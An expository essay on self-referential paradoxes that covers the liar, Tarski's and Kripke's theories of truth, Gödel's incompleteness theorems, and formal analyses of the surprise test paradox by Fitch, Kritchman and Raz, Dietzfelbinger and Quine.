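# Self-reference and levels of reasoning in paradoxes of knowledge and prediction

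## Object level, meta level, and statements about themselves

A paradox is an argument that looks sound, starts from premises that look true, and still ends in a contradiction. In the paradoxes of self-reference, the argument is about a statement that refers to itself. The oldest example is the liar, "this sentence is not true", which historians usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. Logicians and philosophers have since found related paradoxes about proof, knowledge and prediction, including a sentence that has no proof, an announcement that its hearers apparently cannot know to be correct, and a forecast that fails because people hear it.

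The surprise test is a puzzle about knowledge. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a teacher whose class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday announces a surprise test for next week, meaning that the students will not be able to know beforehand which day it falls on. A student objects that this is impossible. If the teacher waited until Friday, the students would know on Thursday that only Friday was left, so a surprise test cannot be on Friday. With Friday excluded and Monday past, they would know on Tuesday that the test had to be on Wednesday, so Wednesday is excluded too. That leaves only Monday, and they would know that on Sunday. The students conclude that no surprise test can take place. In Chow's (1998) *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, the teacher gives the test on Wednesday. The confident students are completely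 surprised, so the announcement was correct. Chow counted nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle and found no agreement among them about where the students go wrong.

### Claims about the world and claims about reasoning

The teacher's announcement mixes two kinds of claim. "There is a test on Friday" is an object-level claim about the world, which anyone can check by sitting in the classroom on Friday. "The students cannot deduce beforehand that the test is on Friday" is a meta-level claim about a piece of reasoning. Watching the classroom is not enough to check it, because one also has to know what the students can reason from. As Chow points out, "not deducible" is vague until somebody lists the axioms (the starting assumptions) from which the date is not supposed to follow.

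A meta-level claim can become false while the object-level claim it concerns stays true. Suppose a teacher promises a test this week, without saying it will be a surprise, and has privately settled on Friday. The object-level claim that the test is on Friday is true all week. The meta-level claim that the students cannot deduce this is true on Monday morning but false by Thursday evening, when they know there has been no test yet and only Friday is left.

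The students' argument is odd because it keeps crossing between the levels. They start with object-level facts (no test on Monday, none on Wednesday) and reach a meta-level conclusion (in that case we could deduce a Friday test). Because the teacher has promised that no such deduction will be available, they then draw a new object-level conclusion (the test is not on Friday), which becomes a premise in the next round. Every day they rule out therefore depends on a claim about what they themselves can deduce. The announcement that makes this claim is also one of the premises they deduce from, and formal versions of it make this dependence explicit.

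### The liar

Logicians separate the levels by distinguishing two languages. The object language is the one under study, and the metalanguage is the one used to describe it. In a Latin grammar for English schoolchildren, Latin is the object language and English is the metalanguage. English can also describe itself with the help of quotation marks. When we say that "snow is white" has three words, we are talking about the sentence rather than about snow. Logic similarly uses ⌜A⌝ as a name for the sentence A, so that one can talk about A without asserting it.

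Alfred Tarski, the Polish logician whose book on truth appeared in 1933, required of any definition of truth that it yield every sentence of the form

A ↔ True(⌜A⌝)

where ↔ means "if and only if". "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This is schema T, and it looks too obvious to cause trouble. Now let L be the sentence "L is not true", and write ¬ for "not".

1. L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), because that is what L states.
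2. L ↔ True(⌜L⌝), by schema T.
3. True(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 is a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives a form of the argument that does not assume every sentence is either true or false, so the usual first reaction, that L must be neither, does not answer it. Suppose L is true. Then things are as L states, so L is not true. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so L is not true. But that is what L states, so L is true.

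Many self-referential sentences are harmless. "This sentence contains four words" is just false. "This sentence is true", which logicians call the truth-teller, is stranger, because we can suppose it either true or false without contradiction. Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, calls self-reference vicious when it produces a paradox and innocuous when it does not, and holds that it can be vicious only if it involves negation "or something equivalent". The quoted phrase is needed to cover Curry's sentence, "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we suppose the sentence is true, then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This proves that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, and so Santa Claus exists. The sentence does not contain the word "not", but classical logic reads "if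 C, then F" as "not C, or F".

Sentences can also refer to each other in a loop. Suppose the front of a postcard reads "the sentence on the back is true" and the back reads "the sentence on the front is false". Neither sentence mentions itself, but the pair is as paradoxical as the liar sentence. Bolander calls this indirect self-reference.

Stephen Yablo found a paradox that seems not to need self-reference. It consists of an endless queue of sentences, each stating that all the sentences behind it are untrue. If one of them is true, then all those behind it are untrue, including the next one. But the next one states that everything behind it is untrue, which is correct, so it is also true, and that is a contradiction. Hence no sentence in the queue is true. But then everything behind the first sentence is untrue, which makes the first sentence true, another contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia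 of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) reports that Graham Priest argues the queue is covertly self-referential, while Yablo disagrees. If Yablo is right, self-reference is neither sufficient nor necessary for a paradox, so each puzzle has to be checked separately.

### Tarski's hierarchy and Kripke's grounded sentences

Tarski used the liar paradox to prove that any theory containing ordinary arithmetic and every instance of schema T is inconsistent. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them, and it is inconsistent if it proves both a sentence and its negation. The proof is the three lines above, except that L is replaced by a sentence of arithmetic that behaves like it, which surprisingly does exist.

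His own solution was to divide truth into levels. The bottom language has no word for truth. The next language up has a predicate "true₁", which applies only to sentences of the bottom language. The one above that has "true₂", which applies to sentences of the two languages below it, and so on without end. Nobody can write the liar sentence in this hierarchy, because its word "true" would have to belong to a higher level than the sentence that contains it. One can sort knowledge the same way, into knowledge about the world, knowledge about that knowledge, and higher levels.

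Tarski's hierarchy also rules out much ordinary talk. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) takes its examples from the Watergate scandal. John Dean, formerly President Nixon's counsel, asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false. Nixon replies that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each man means to include the other's remark. The hierarchy makes this impossible, because each remark would have to be on a higher level than the other. Yet people often have no difficulty deciding who is right.

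Kripke kept a single word "true" and defined it in stages. At the start, "true" and "false" apply to no sentences, so any claim that a sentence is true or false is "undefined", or not yet settled. Sentences that do not mention truth get their values from the facts. At the next stage, "true" and "false" apply to those sentences, which settles some further sentences, and the process repeats. A general claim such as "everything he says is false" becomes false as soon as one thing he says is true, even if other things he says are still undefined.

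Suppose Dean has made one plain true statement about Watergate, and all of Nixon's other statements about it are plain falsehoods.

- At stage 0 the plain statements have their values, and both sweeping remarks are undefined.
- At stage 1 "true" applies to Dean's plain statement. That is a counterexample to Nixon's remark, which is therefore false.
- At stage 2 "false" applies to Nixon's remark as well. Now everything Nixon has said about Watergate is false, so Dean's remark is true.

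The process adds truth values and never withdraws one. After enough stages (infinitely many, in general), it reaches a fixed point, where another stage would change nothing and the language contains its own truth predicate. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if its truth value can be traced back to sentences that do not mention truth, and ungrounded otherwise. The liar and the truth-teller are both ungrounded, but only the truth-teller can be assigned a truth value without contradiction.

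Whether a sentence is grounded often depends on the facts, not on its wording. In Kripke's example, Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Usually these remarks are unproblematic. But if Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, and Jones has said nothing else on the subject, both remarks are paradoxical, even if neither man knows it. Kripke concluded that no test of grammar or meaning could rule out paradoxical sentences in advance.

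The value "undefined" matters here because the process may not settle without it. If every sentence must be either true or false from the start, a liar sentence that is true at one stage is false at the next, then true again. The revision theory of truth, which Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed, takes this endless alternation to be the right description of the liar.

In Kripke's solution the liar is undefined, but his language has no way to express that. If we add a word for "undefined", we can write "this sentence is either false or undefined", which is paradoxical again. Saying that the liar is undefined therefore requires a metalanguage, and Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us".

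### Self-reference without the word "this"

Arithmetic has no word "this", and its formulas are about numbers, not sentences. It can still contain a sentence like L, and an English trick of W. V. Quine's helps show how. *Self-reference*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, builds the formal proof from this trick.

Take a phrase that could end a sentence. Write it once inside quotation marks, and then write it again after them. Most phrases give nonsense. This one does not:

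"Yields a sentence of fewer than thirty words when appended to its own quotation" yields a sentence of fewer than thirty words when appended to its own quotation.

The sentence "'Yields a sentence of fewer than thirty words when appended to its own quotation' yields a sentence of fewer than thirty words when appended to its own quotation" refers to itself without using "this" or "I". It describes appending the quoted phrase to its own quotation, and doing so produces the same sentence. The sentence is true because it has twenty-eight words. Quine's original has "yields a falsehood" in place of "yields a sentence of fewer than thirty words", which makes it a version of the liar paradox. The same construction can make a sentence ascribe any other property to itself.

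In arithmetic, code numbers replace quotation marks. Each formula has its own code number, so statements about formulas become statements about numbers. Quine's procedure becomes an operation on code numbers, which Chow writes as D. D(m, n) is the code number of the sentence produced by replacing the variable x in formula number m with the numeral for n. If formula number 12 were "x is even", then D(12, 7) would be the code number of "7 is even", and D(12, 12) would be the code number of "12 is even". Arithmetic can express D because D can be calculated.

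Now choose any property φ that arithmetic can express.

1. Write down the formula φ(D(x, x)). In words: the sentence one gets by putting x into formula number x has the property φ.
2. This formula has a code number. Call it h.
3. Put h in place of x. The result is the sentence φ(D(h, h)). Call it S.
4. D(h, h) is the code number of whatever one gets by putting h into formula number h. Formula number h is the one from step 1, and putting h into it gives S. So D(h, h) is the code number of S.

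S therefore holds if and only if S has the property φ, and the theory can prove this:

S ↔ φ(⌜S⌝)

By the diagonal lemma, for any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. If arithmetic could express "not true", the lemma would supply line 1 of the liar argument, and schema T would then yield a contradiction. Arithmetic therefore cannot express its own truth, which is Tarski's theorem.

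Kripke thought that Gödel, who first used the construction, had made self-referential sentences as legitimate as arithmetic. *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* adds that S describes a formula that turns out to be S, rather than picking itself out by name. Similarly, a sentence about "the only sentence in bold italics on page 5" might itself be that sentence. The difference doesn't affect the derivations, which use only the equivalence. Kripke also accepted direct naming. We can give the name "Jack" to the words "Jack is short", and the sentence is then meaningful and true. So we can't resolve a paradox merely by declaring self-reference illegal, and Chow gives the same warning about the surprise test.

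### The Gödel sentence and incompleteness

Truth is not among the properties that arithmetic can express, but provability is. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Such a list has a code number too, and checking it is a calculation. So arithmetic can express "some number is the code of a proof of A", for which logicians write □A. Kurt Gödel applied the construction to "not provable" in 1931 and obtained a sentence G with

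G ↔ ¬□G

The liar sentence L has the same form as G, L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), but G produces no contradiction. Let T be a consistent theory that contains arithmetic.

Suppose T proves G. Then a proof exists, and T can verify it by calculation, so T proves □G. But T also proves ¬□G, because that is equivalent to G. This would make T inconsistent, so T does not prove G.

Suppose T proves the negation of G. Then T proves □G, the statement that some number is the code of a proof of G. But the previous step showed that there is no such proof, and T proves of each particular number that it is not the code of one. Gödel assumed that his theory never proves that a number with some property exists while also proving of 0, 1, 2 and every other number that it lacks the property. This condition, called ω-consistency, is somewhat stronger than consistency, and under it T does not prove the negation of G either.

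So T leaves G undecided. Anyone who accepts that T is consistent can conclude that G is true, since G states that it has no proof in T, and it has none. This reasoning is about T, at the meta level, so it does not count as a proof in T.

The liar leads to a contradiction because schema T makes A and True(⌜A⌝) equivalent for every sentence A. Provability doesn't satisfy this schema, since a sentence such as G can be true without being provable. Bolander uses this difference to prove Gödel's theorem. If arithmetic were ω-consistent and also complete, meaning that it proved or disproved every sentence, then "provable" would satisfy schema T. The liar argument would then work inside arithmetic, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent. So if arithmetic is ω-consistent, it must be incomplete. Knowledge lies between truth and proof, because whatever somebody knows is true. The paradox of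 the knower arises when a reasoner comes to know a sentence like G by following the argument for it.

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any ω-consistent theory that contains arithmetic and has axioms a machine could list can neither prove nor disprove some sentence of arithmetic. Adding G as an axiom does not make the theory complete, because the enlarged theory has its own notion of proof, and the diagonal lemma supplies a new sentence that the enlarged theory cannot prove.

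McGee (2004) states the second theorem in *Logic II* as "no consistent system of axioms can prove its own consistency" (again, the system has to contain enough arithmetic). The first half of the argument above showed that if T is consistent, G has no proof in T. Every step of that reasoning is elementary enough for T to reproduce, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do. A proof of T's consistency therefore has to come from outside T, usually from a stronger theory, whose own consistency raises the same question. Löb's theorem extends the result from consistency to trust in single proofs, so it bears on any agent that has to rely on its own proofs.

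## The surprise test as a statement about what can be deduced from it

The students claim to have proved that no surprise test can take place. A proof needs premises, so the obvious way to find their mistake is to write the premises down. Chow thinks that resolving any paradox takes two steps. The first is to state the argument exactly, defining the vague terms and spelling out every inference, and the second is to look for the fault. Sometimes the first step is enough, because it shows that the argument uses one word in two senses. In other cases one finds only a set of assumptions that cannot all be true. Chow counts that as a resolution too. It may be interesting to ask which assumption to give up, but resolving the paradox doesn't usually require an answer.

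Chow explains the hundred papers in the same way. Most people who think about the puzzle solve it to their own satisfaction, and he believes that most published authors did find a resolution. The story is vague enough to allow several exact versions, and authors who had solved one version dismissed the solutions to the others. One group, which he calls the logical school, leaves out knowledge and belief and takes "surprise" to mean that the students cannot deduce the date. The word surely means more than that, but it means at least that, since students who had proved that the test was on Wednesday would not be surprised to get it on Wednesday.

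### Three versions of the announcement

Chow tries three ways of filling in what the students are supposed to deduce the date from. In each version the teacher promises a test next week whose date will not be deducible in advance

- (a) from no assumptions at all;
- (b) from the assumption that there will be a test next week;
- (c) from this announcement.

Version (a) is easy to fulfil. Suppose it is Thursday evening and there has been no test. Logic alone does not guarantee that there will be a test at all, so the students cannot deduce that there will be one on Friday. A Friday test would therefore keep the promise, and the first step of the students' argument, which rules out Friday, fails.

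Under (b) the argument does start. If there has been no test by Thursday evening, the students can combine this with the assumption that there will be a test and deduce that it will be on Friday. A Friday test would therefore break the promise of surprise. On Wednesday evening two days remain, and the students would like to say that Friday is impossible, so the test must be tomorrow. But they excluded Friday by using the promise of surprise, and the only assumption (b) allows is that there will be a test next week. That assumption leaves Friday open, so the students cannot deduce a Thursday test, and the argument excludes only Friday.

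To rule out Thursday as well, the students must include the promise of surprise among the premises from which they deduce the date. This gives (c), which refers to itself. R. Shaw made this diagnosis in a short 1958 paper in *Mind* and blamed the paradox on the self-reference. That is a natural conclusion, since a mathematician would reject a definition that used the term it was defining. Chow replies that Gödel's technique makes some self-referential sentences legitimate, so someone has to check whether it works for (c), as Frederic Fitch did in 1964.

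### Fitch's sentence and its refutation

Fitch's construction is easiest to follow with a week of two days. Let Q₁ mean that the test is on day one and Q₂ that it is on day two. Write → for "implies" and ∧ for "and", and let □A mean, as before, that a theory T containing arithmetic proves A. The announcement is a sentence S with

S ↔ (Q₁ ∧ ¬□(S → Q₁)) or else (Q₂ ∧ ¬□((S ∧ ¬Q₁) → Q₂))

"Or else" means that exactly one of the two halves holds. So S means that either the test is on day one and nobody can deduce this from S, or it is on day two and nobody can deduce this from S and the fact that there was no test on day one.

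S appears on both sides, but the right-hand side uses only the code number of S, from which one can calculate the code number of "S → Q₁". The diagonal lemma therefore guarantees that such a sentence exists.

The students' argument now becomes a proof in T.

1. (S ∧ ¬Q₁) → Q₂. If S holds, one of its halves holds. Without a test on day one it can only be the half about day two, which includes Q₂.
2. □((S ∧ ¬Q₁) → Q₂). Line 1 has a proof, and T can verify a proof by calculation.
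3. S → Q₁. Line 2 contradicts the half about day two. So if S holds, the half about day one holds, and it includes Q₁.
4. □(S → Q₁). Line 3 has a proof, and T can verify that one too.
5. ¬S. Line 4 contradicts the half about day one, so both halves are false.

Lines 1 to 3 are the students' reason for excluding the last day, and lines 4 and 5 exclude the day before it. The argument does not require exactly two days, and with five it has more rounds. With one day, S states that there will be a test tomorrow and that this does not follow from S. But S implies that there will be a test tomorrow, and T can prove this, so S is false. The reasoning is also formal enough for a computer to check. *Theory Surprise_Paradox* takes up Fitch's formulation in Isabelle, a program for checking proofs.

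The result is less dramatic than the liar paradox because S is simply false, and T can prove this without contradiction. S refers to what T can prove from it, not to its own truth, so the argument does not need schema T.

However, the falsity of S leaves open whether there will be a test. S combines an object-level claim (there is a test) with a meta-level claim (its date does not follow from S), and it is false if either claim is false. The meta-level claim must be false because T refutes S, so everything follows from S, including a test on day one and a test on day two. So if the teacher meant (c), the students were right that she could not keep her word, but wrong to conclude that they would have no test.

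### Weaker announcements

Fitch looked for a weaker announcement that could be true. He suggested that in practice people mean a surprise test to be a surprise only if it falls before the last day. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (Ghari, 2014) sets out the resulting sentence, which differs from S only in the half about day two. That half now states only that Q₂ does not follow from the announcement alone, without the added premise that day one has passed. Line 1 of the derivation is then harmless, and Fitch called the new sentence "apparently self-consistent".

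Kripke wrote to Fitch with a proof that arithmetic refutes the new sentence, S′, as well. His argument, as Ghari gives it, uses Löb's theorem, but the second incompleteness theorem also suffices. Whichever half of S′ holds, S′ implies that a certain claim about the date does not follow from it. Everything follows from a contradictory sentence, so S′ implies that S′ does not contradict T. The theory consisting of T and S′ therefore proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so T refutes S′.

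This argument does not depend on anything about tests or dates. Suppose a teacher announces, "There will be a test on Friday, and it does not follow from this announcement that Paris is in Germany." If we formalise this announcement in Fitch's way, T refutes it too, for the same reason. It would be strange to conclude that nobody can truthfully say this in a classroom. The example suggests that provability in a fixed theory is a poor way to represent what students can work out.

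Fitch also had a conditional version: if this statement is deducible, then there will be exactly one test, and its date will not be deducible from this statement. If T does not prove the statement, its condition is unmet, so the statement is true. If T does prove it, its second part must hold, but by the five lines above it cannot. The statement is therefore true exactly when T does not prove it, which makes it equivalent to the Gödel sentence G. If T is consistent, the statement is true and T does not prove it. But the students learn nothing about the test from the statement, because it would also be true in a week without a test.

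### Levels of surprise

Version (b) was too weak for the students' argument, and (c) was so strong that it contradicted itself. Between them are other announcements that don't refer to themselves. Let A₀ be the plain announcement that there will be a test on one of the five days. Let A₁ add that the students will not be able to deduce the date in advance from A₀, let A₂ add that they will not be able to deduce it from A₁, and so on. The online essay *The Unexpected Hanging Paradox* gives a table of this kind for the version in which a judge sentences a prisoner to a surprise hanging. In the table for the test below, each cell gives the status of the announcement if the test is on that day.

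| Announcement | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₀ | true | true | true | true | true |
| A₁ | true | true | true | true | false: deducible from A₀ |
| A₂ | true | true | true | false: deducible from A₁ | false |
| A₃ | true | true | false: deducible from A₂ | false | false |
| A₄ | true | false: deducible from A₃ | false | false | false |
| A₅ | false: deducible from A₄ | false | false | false | false |

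A₁ is Chow's version (b). It rules out Friday, because if there has been no test by Thursday evening, students can deduce from A₀ that it will be on Friday. A₁ therefore implies a test between Monday and Thursday, so if there has been no test by Wednesday evening, students can deduce from A₁ that it will be on Thursday. A₂ rules out Thursday for this reason. Each further announcement rules out the last remaining day, until A₄ leaves only Monday. A₅ is impossible to fulfil, because it requires a Monday test that students cannot deduce from A₄, which already implies a Monday test.

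If the teacher gives the test on Wednesday, A₁ and A₂ come true and A₃ does not. On Tuesday evening, students who reasoned from A₂ would have ruled out every day except Wednesday.

The students work down this table one row at a time, using A₁ to exclude Friday, A₂ to exclude Thursday and A₃ to exclude Wednesday, and treating all three as the same announcement. Each step is correct for some reading of "surprise", but the reading changes from one day to the next. For the argument to work with one fixed reading, the table would need a fixed point, a row identical to the one below it, where surprise relative to the announcement is the same as surprise as the announcement defines it. Any row that leaves some days open has a last open day, which the next row removes, so the only fixed point is the row with no days left.

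We can also show directly that (c) requires every level at once. S implies that there is a test, which is A₀, so the students can deduce from S whatever they can deduce from A₀. If S is true, they cannot deduce the date from S, so they cannot deduce it from A₀ either. S therefore implies A₁. By the same reasoning it implies A₂, and so on to A₅, which is impossible.

This counts against Shaw's verdict. A₅ is an ordinary, if long, statement about a statement about a statement, with no self-reference, and it is already contradictory in a five-day week. Self-reference does make (c) fail in a week of any length, whereas without it a ten-day week would need A₁₀. But the contradiction comes from promising more levels of surprise than the number of days allows.

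### Whether the teacher kept her word

Many philosophers rejected Fitch's analysis because of how the story ends. The teacher gives the test on Wednesday, the students are surprised, and everyone agrees that she did what she announced. Since a contradictory announcement cannot come true, these philosophers concluded that the mistake must be the students' and not, as Fitch held, the teacher's.

Chow replies that the analysis is about what the students must take the teacher to mean, so it does not blame her. They have to read the announcement as (c) to carry out their argument. If she did mean (c), she was wrong, even after the test. More probably, she meant something else and the students misread her. The statement that came true on Wednesday was something like "the students will be psychologically surprised", and they could not have used that to rule out all five days.

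The reply seems right, and the table makes it more definite. The teacher could have meant A₁, which is also a statement about deduction and is fulfilled by a Wednesday test, so we don't have to turn to psychology to find a possible meaning. This also explains why the students' reasoning seems right at first. If she meant A₁, they are correct to exclude Friday, and most people who hear the story doubt only the later steps.

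Critics also point out that a teacher who secretly decides on a surprise test causes no paradox. The paradox arises only when she tells the class, so they argue that it cannot lie only in the content of what she says. Chow answers that telling the class changes the content. Said aloud, "there will be a surprise test" means that there will be one even though she has just told them so, and the words "this announcement" in (c) account for that. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the formal version gives the students the announcement as a premise without considering whether they believe it or are justified in believing it. Those questions require a theory of knowledge as well as a theory of proof.

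Another defense of the teacher is that real students cannot check all possible proofs. Suppose the student is a computer program that each evening checks every proof of up to N symbols. The teacher announces that, on the evening before the test, this program will not find a proof that her announcement and the days gone by imply a test tomorrow. The diagonal lemma can produce this announcement too, although the announcement now has to contain a description of the program as well as a reference to itself.

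If N is large, the teacher is no better off. The proof that excludes the last day is short, so the program finds it. Writing out that proof proves that the program finds it, which gives a somewhat longer proof that excludes the day before. The program finds this proof too, and the same step repeats for each earlier day. On the first evening, the program has therefore refuted the announcement and can derive from it both that the test is on Monday and that it is on Tuesday. A small N can stop this process, because each proof must include a check of the previous one and so is longer. If the program can manage the proof for Friday but not the one for Thursday, the teacher can keep her word by giving the test on Thursday. The limit on proof length then has the same effect as stopping at A₁.

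### The assumption of consistency

In *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Kritchman and Raz (2010) are dissatisfied with Fitch's definition for another reason. Because S contradicts itself, the students can use it on Tuesday evening to prove that the test is on Wednesday, and also that it is on Thursday. Nobody would say that these students know the test is on Wednesday, yet the whole approach depended on using provability in place of knowledge.

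They therefore change the definition. Let m be the day of the test, numbered from 1 for Monday to 5 for Friday. For Fitch, a test on day i is no surprise if the students can prove from S that

if m ≥ i, then m = i.

For Kritchman and Raz, the students must in addition be unable to prove from S, for any other day j, that

if m ≥ i, then m = j.

To know the date, they have to be able to prove exactly one date. They can prove two dates only if T and S are jointly inconsistent, so the new condition makes no difference to anyone who assumes consistency.

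It makes a difference to the proof. S implies that m is between 1 and 5, so the students can prove that if m ≥ 5, then m = 5. Under Fitch's definition a Friday test would be no surprise, S promises a surprise, and therefore m ≠ 5. Under the new definition the students must first show that they cannot also prove some other date for the same evening. For this they need the consistency of T together with S. So all they get is:

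if T and S are consistent together, then m ≠ 5.

By the second incompleteness theorem, T and S cannot jointly prove their own consistency (unless they are inconsistent). To exclude Thursday, the students would have to prove from S that if m ≥ 4, then m = 4, and they can prove this only if they also assume consistency. Kritchman and Raz conclude that the original argument relied on an unstated assumption that the students' theory could prove its own consistency. Without that assumption, the teacher can give the test on any day except Friday.

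The refutation of Fitch's announcement does not work against the new one either. If T refuted the new announcement, the students could prove every date from it. They would never have exactly one date, so any test would count as a surprise. The announcement would then amount to "there will be a test this week", and T would have refuted that. But no consistent theory of arithmetic can disprove that a school test will take place, so T does not refute the announcement. It is true if the test is on any day from Monday to Thursday, the same days as for A₁.

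Kritchman and Raz also reverse the argument to obtain a new proof of the second incompleteness theorem. The complexity of a number is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin had shown that for any consistent T there is a limit L such that T cannot prove, for any particular number, that its complexity is above L. There are too few short programs to print every number from 0 to 2^(L+1), so at least one of these numbers has complexity above L. Let m be the number of them with complexity above L.

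Suppose m = 1. Then all the other numbers have short programs, and T can prove this by running the programs. By elimination, T can prove that the one remaining number has complexity above L. If T is consistent, Chaitin's theorem rules this out, so m is at least 2. If T could prove its own consistency, it could prove that m is at least 2, exclude m = 2 in the same way, and continue until m was larger than the number of candidates. So T, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. This is the students' elimination argument, with m in place of the day of the test. The method is sound, but in both cases it stops after one step without the assumption of consistency.

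This is less convincing as a diagnosis of the classroom story. Kritchman and Raz say that the test cannot be on Friday if the students believe that T and S are consistent. Suppose they do believe it, and it is Wednesday evening with no test so far. They infer from this belief that m ≠ 5, so they conclude that the test is on Thursday. A Thursday test would still satisfy the announcement, because the definition counts only what follows from S, and their belief in consistency does not follow from S. But these students would not be surprised. The definition again fails to reflect what the students know, which was the complaint against Fitch. However, belief in consistency removes the surprise from only one more day, and a Wednesday test would surprise even these students.

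### Two readings of "there must be a test"

Dietzfelbinger (2026), in *Dismantling the Surprise Test "Paradox"*, makes the boldest claim, that full self-reference, unrestricted mathematical proof and a truthful teacher can coexist without contradiction. Fitch's five-line argument appears to show that they cannot.

Dietzfelbinger gives the teacher six options, a test on one of the five days or no test. The students' knowledge amounts to a list of the options they cannot rule out. A test on a given day surprises them if the list still contains a later day or the option of no test.

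In this setting, "there must be a test" can mean either that the teacher has actually chosen one of the days or that "no test" is not on the students' list. The first can be true without the second, just as a coin under a cup can be heads up while tails remains on the list of anyone who has not looked. According to Dietzfelbinger, the truth of the announcement gives the students only the first claim, but they carry on as if they had crossed "no test" off their list. They do the same with "the test cannot be on Friday", and again with Thursday, Wednesday and Tuesday, which makes five unjustified steps. They make a further mistake at the end, when they reach a contradiction and take it as proof that there will be no test.

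If "no test" stays on the list, a test on any of the five days is a surprise, even on Friday, because that morning the students can prove only that the test is that day or not at all.

To keep the self-reference, Dietzfelbinger has the teacher announce instead that there is at least one day on which a test would surprise the students, even if they use the truth of this very statement in their proofs. Its truth depends on the students' list, not on her choice. So if it is true, adding it to their premises removes nothing from the list, and a test on any of the surprising days would still surprise them. He compares her to a chess player who announces that she will checkmate her opponent in one move. The opponent can already see from the board that she has such a move, so he learns nothing from the announcement, and he still cannot prove that she will play it.

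This does not refute Fitch's derivation. Line 1 can go from "no test on day one" to "a test on day two" because S includes the claim that there is a test, and deducible means deducible from S. In Dietzfelbinger's terms, Fitch has taken "no test" off the list at the start. Dietzfelbinger agrees that this leads to a contradiction. He proves that any set of premises is inconsistent if it implies both that there is a test and that the test is surprising relative to those same premises. The claim of coexistence holds for a weaker announcement, which is only about what the teacher is able to do, not what she will do.

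He also proves a version of the contradiction in modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", without self-reference. In this version, the students cannot consistently treat a surprise test as certain, although they can treat it as possible. This fits the result for A₅ in the table.

It is doubtful that the students heard the weaker announcement. In Dietzfelbinger's telling, they are sure that their teacher speaks the truth, so they should also be sure that there will be a test, and "no test" should not be on their list. He answers that we may assume the teacher is truthful and sensible, but the students may not use this as an axiom, because her behaviour would then be predictable and surprise would be impossible. This is a good reason why they cannot rely on the whole announcement, but hardly a reason why they cannot rely on its first half, that there will be a test. If they rely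 on that half, Friday drops out and the other four days remain. Dietzfelbinger gets the same result for the case in which a rule guarantees a test, and this result is A₁ again.

A teacher who never tests on a Friday makes quizzes on the other days easier to predict, though. Chow reports an unpublished calculation by Karl Narveson that treats surprise as a matter of degree. The teacher gives one quiz every week, and each day has a fixed probability. The less likely a quiz is on the day it comes, given that there has been none so far that week, the greater the surprise, which Narveson measures by the logarithm of that probability. A Friday quiz surprises nobody, because by then it is certain. Yet to make the average surprise as large as possible, the teacher should give Monday to Thursday probabilities of about 16.2, 16.5, 17.1 and 18.4 per cent, and Friday 31.7 per cent. Friday gets the highest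 probability because the chance of a Friday quiz makes students less sure of a quiz on each of the other four days.

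## The surprise test as a claim about what the students can know

Fitch's derivation gives the students the teacher's announcement as a premise. Real students can rely on the announcement only if they know that it is true, and it is not obvious that they do. Suppose the week has only one class, and the teacher says, "There will be a test tomorrow, and you do not know that there will be." If the students knew this, they would know that there will be a test tomorrow. But then the second half of the announcement would be false, and nobody can know a falsehood. So the students do not know that the announcement is true. It can still be true, because it may leave them unsure whether there will be a test, and the teacher may then give one.

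W. V. Quine argued in 1953 that the same goes for a longer week. The students' elimination argument assumes that they know the announcement is true, and it ends in absurdity. In Quine's view, the absurdity refutes only that assumption, and the announcement may well be true. If no test has come by Thursday evening, the students must therefore allow that there may be none at all, so even a Friday test would surprise them. A year earlier, Paul Weiss had also denied that the students know the announcement is true, because he held that a statement about a free choice is neither true nor false until somebody makes the choice. Quine saw no need to give up classical logic to solve the puzzle.

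His verdict is hard to reconcile with ordinary classrooms, where students learn from their teachers which topics are coming up and how the grading works, and seem to learn about surprise tests in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it disproportionate to reply that nobody knows anything about the future.

*The Surprise Examination Paradox in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Marcoci, 2010) retells A. J. Ayer's version with playing cards, which raises a more specific problem for Quine. A dealer puts the ace of spades somewhere in a deck and claims that, as he turns the cards over one by one, the audience will not be able to predict when the ace will appear. The audience has inspected the deck, so they know the object-level claim that it contains the ace is true. They have only the dealer's word for the meta-level claim that they cannot predict when it will appear. After fifty-one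 other cards, they know that the last one is the ace, however little they trust the dealer. Quine's treatment of the last day therefore fails for the last card, but his main point still holds, because the audience may still not know that the ace is in an unpredictable place.

### A truth that its hearer cannot know

The one-day announcement is a Moore sentence, a type named after G. E. Moore, whose 1942 example was "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." It would be absurd to assert this, yet it could be true. The absurdity depends on who is speaking and when. Other people can sensibly say that Moore went to the pictures and does not believe it, and Moore can say that he went but did not believe it at the time.

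A five-line proof shows that the person such a sentence is about cannot know it. Let p be any statement, and let Kp mean that the students know that p.

1. K(p ∧ ¬Kp). This is the assumption to be refuted.
2. Kp ∧ K¬Kp. Whoever knows two things together knows each of them.
3. ¬Kp. Whatever the students know is true, and by line 2 they know ¬Kp.
4. Kp ∧ ¬Kp, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp), because the assumption led to a contradiction.

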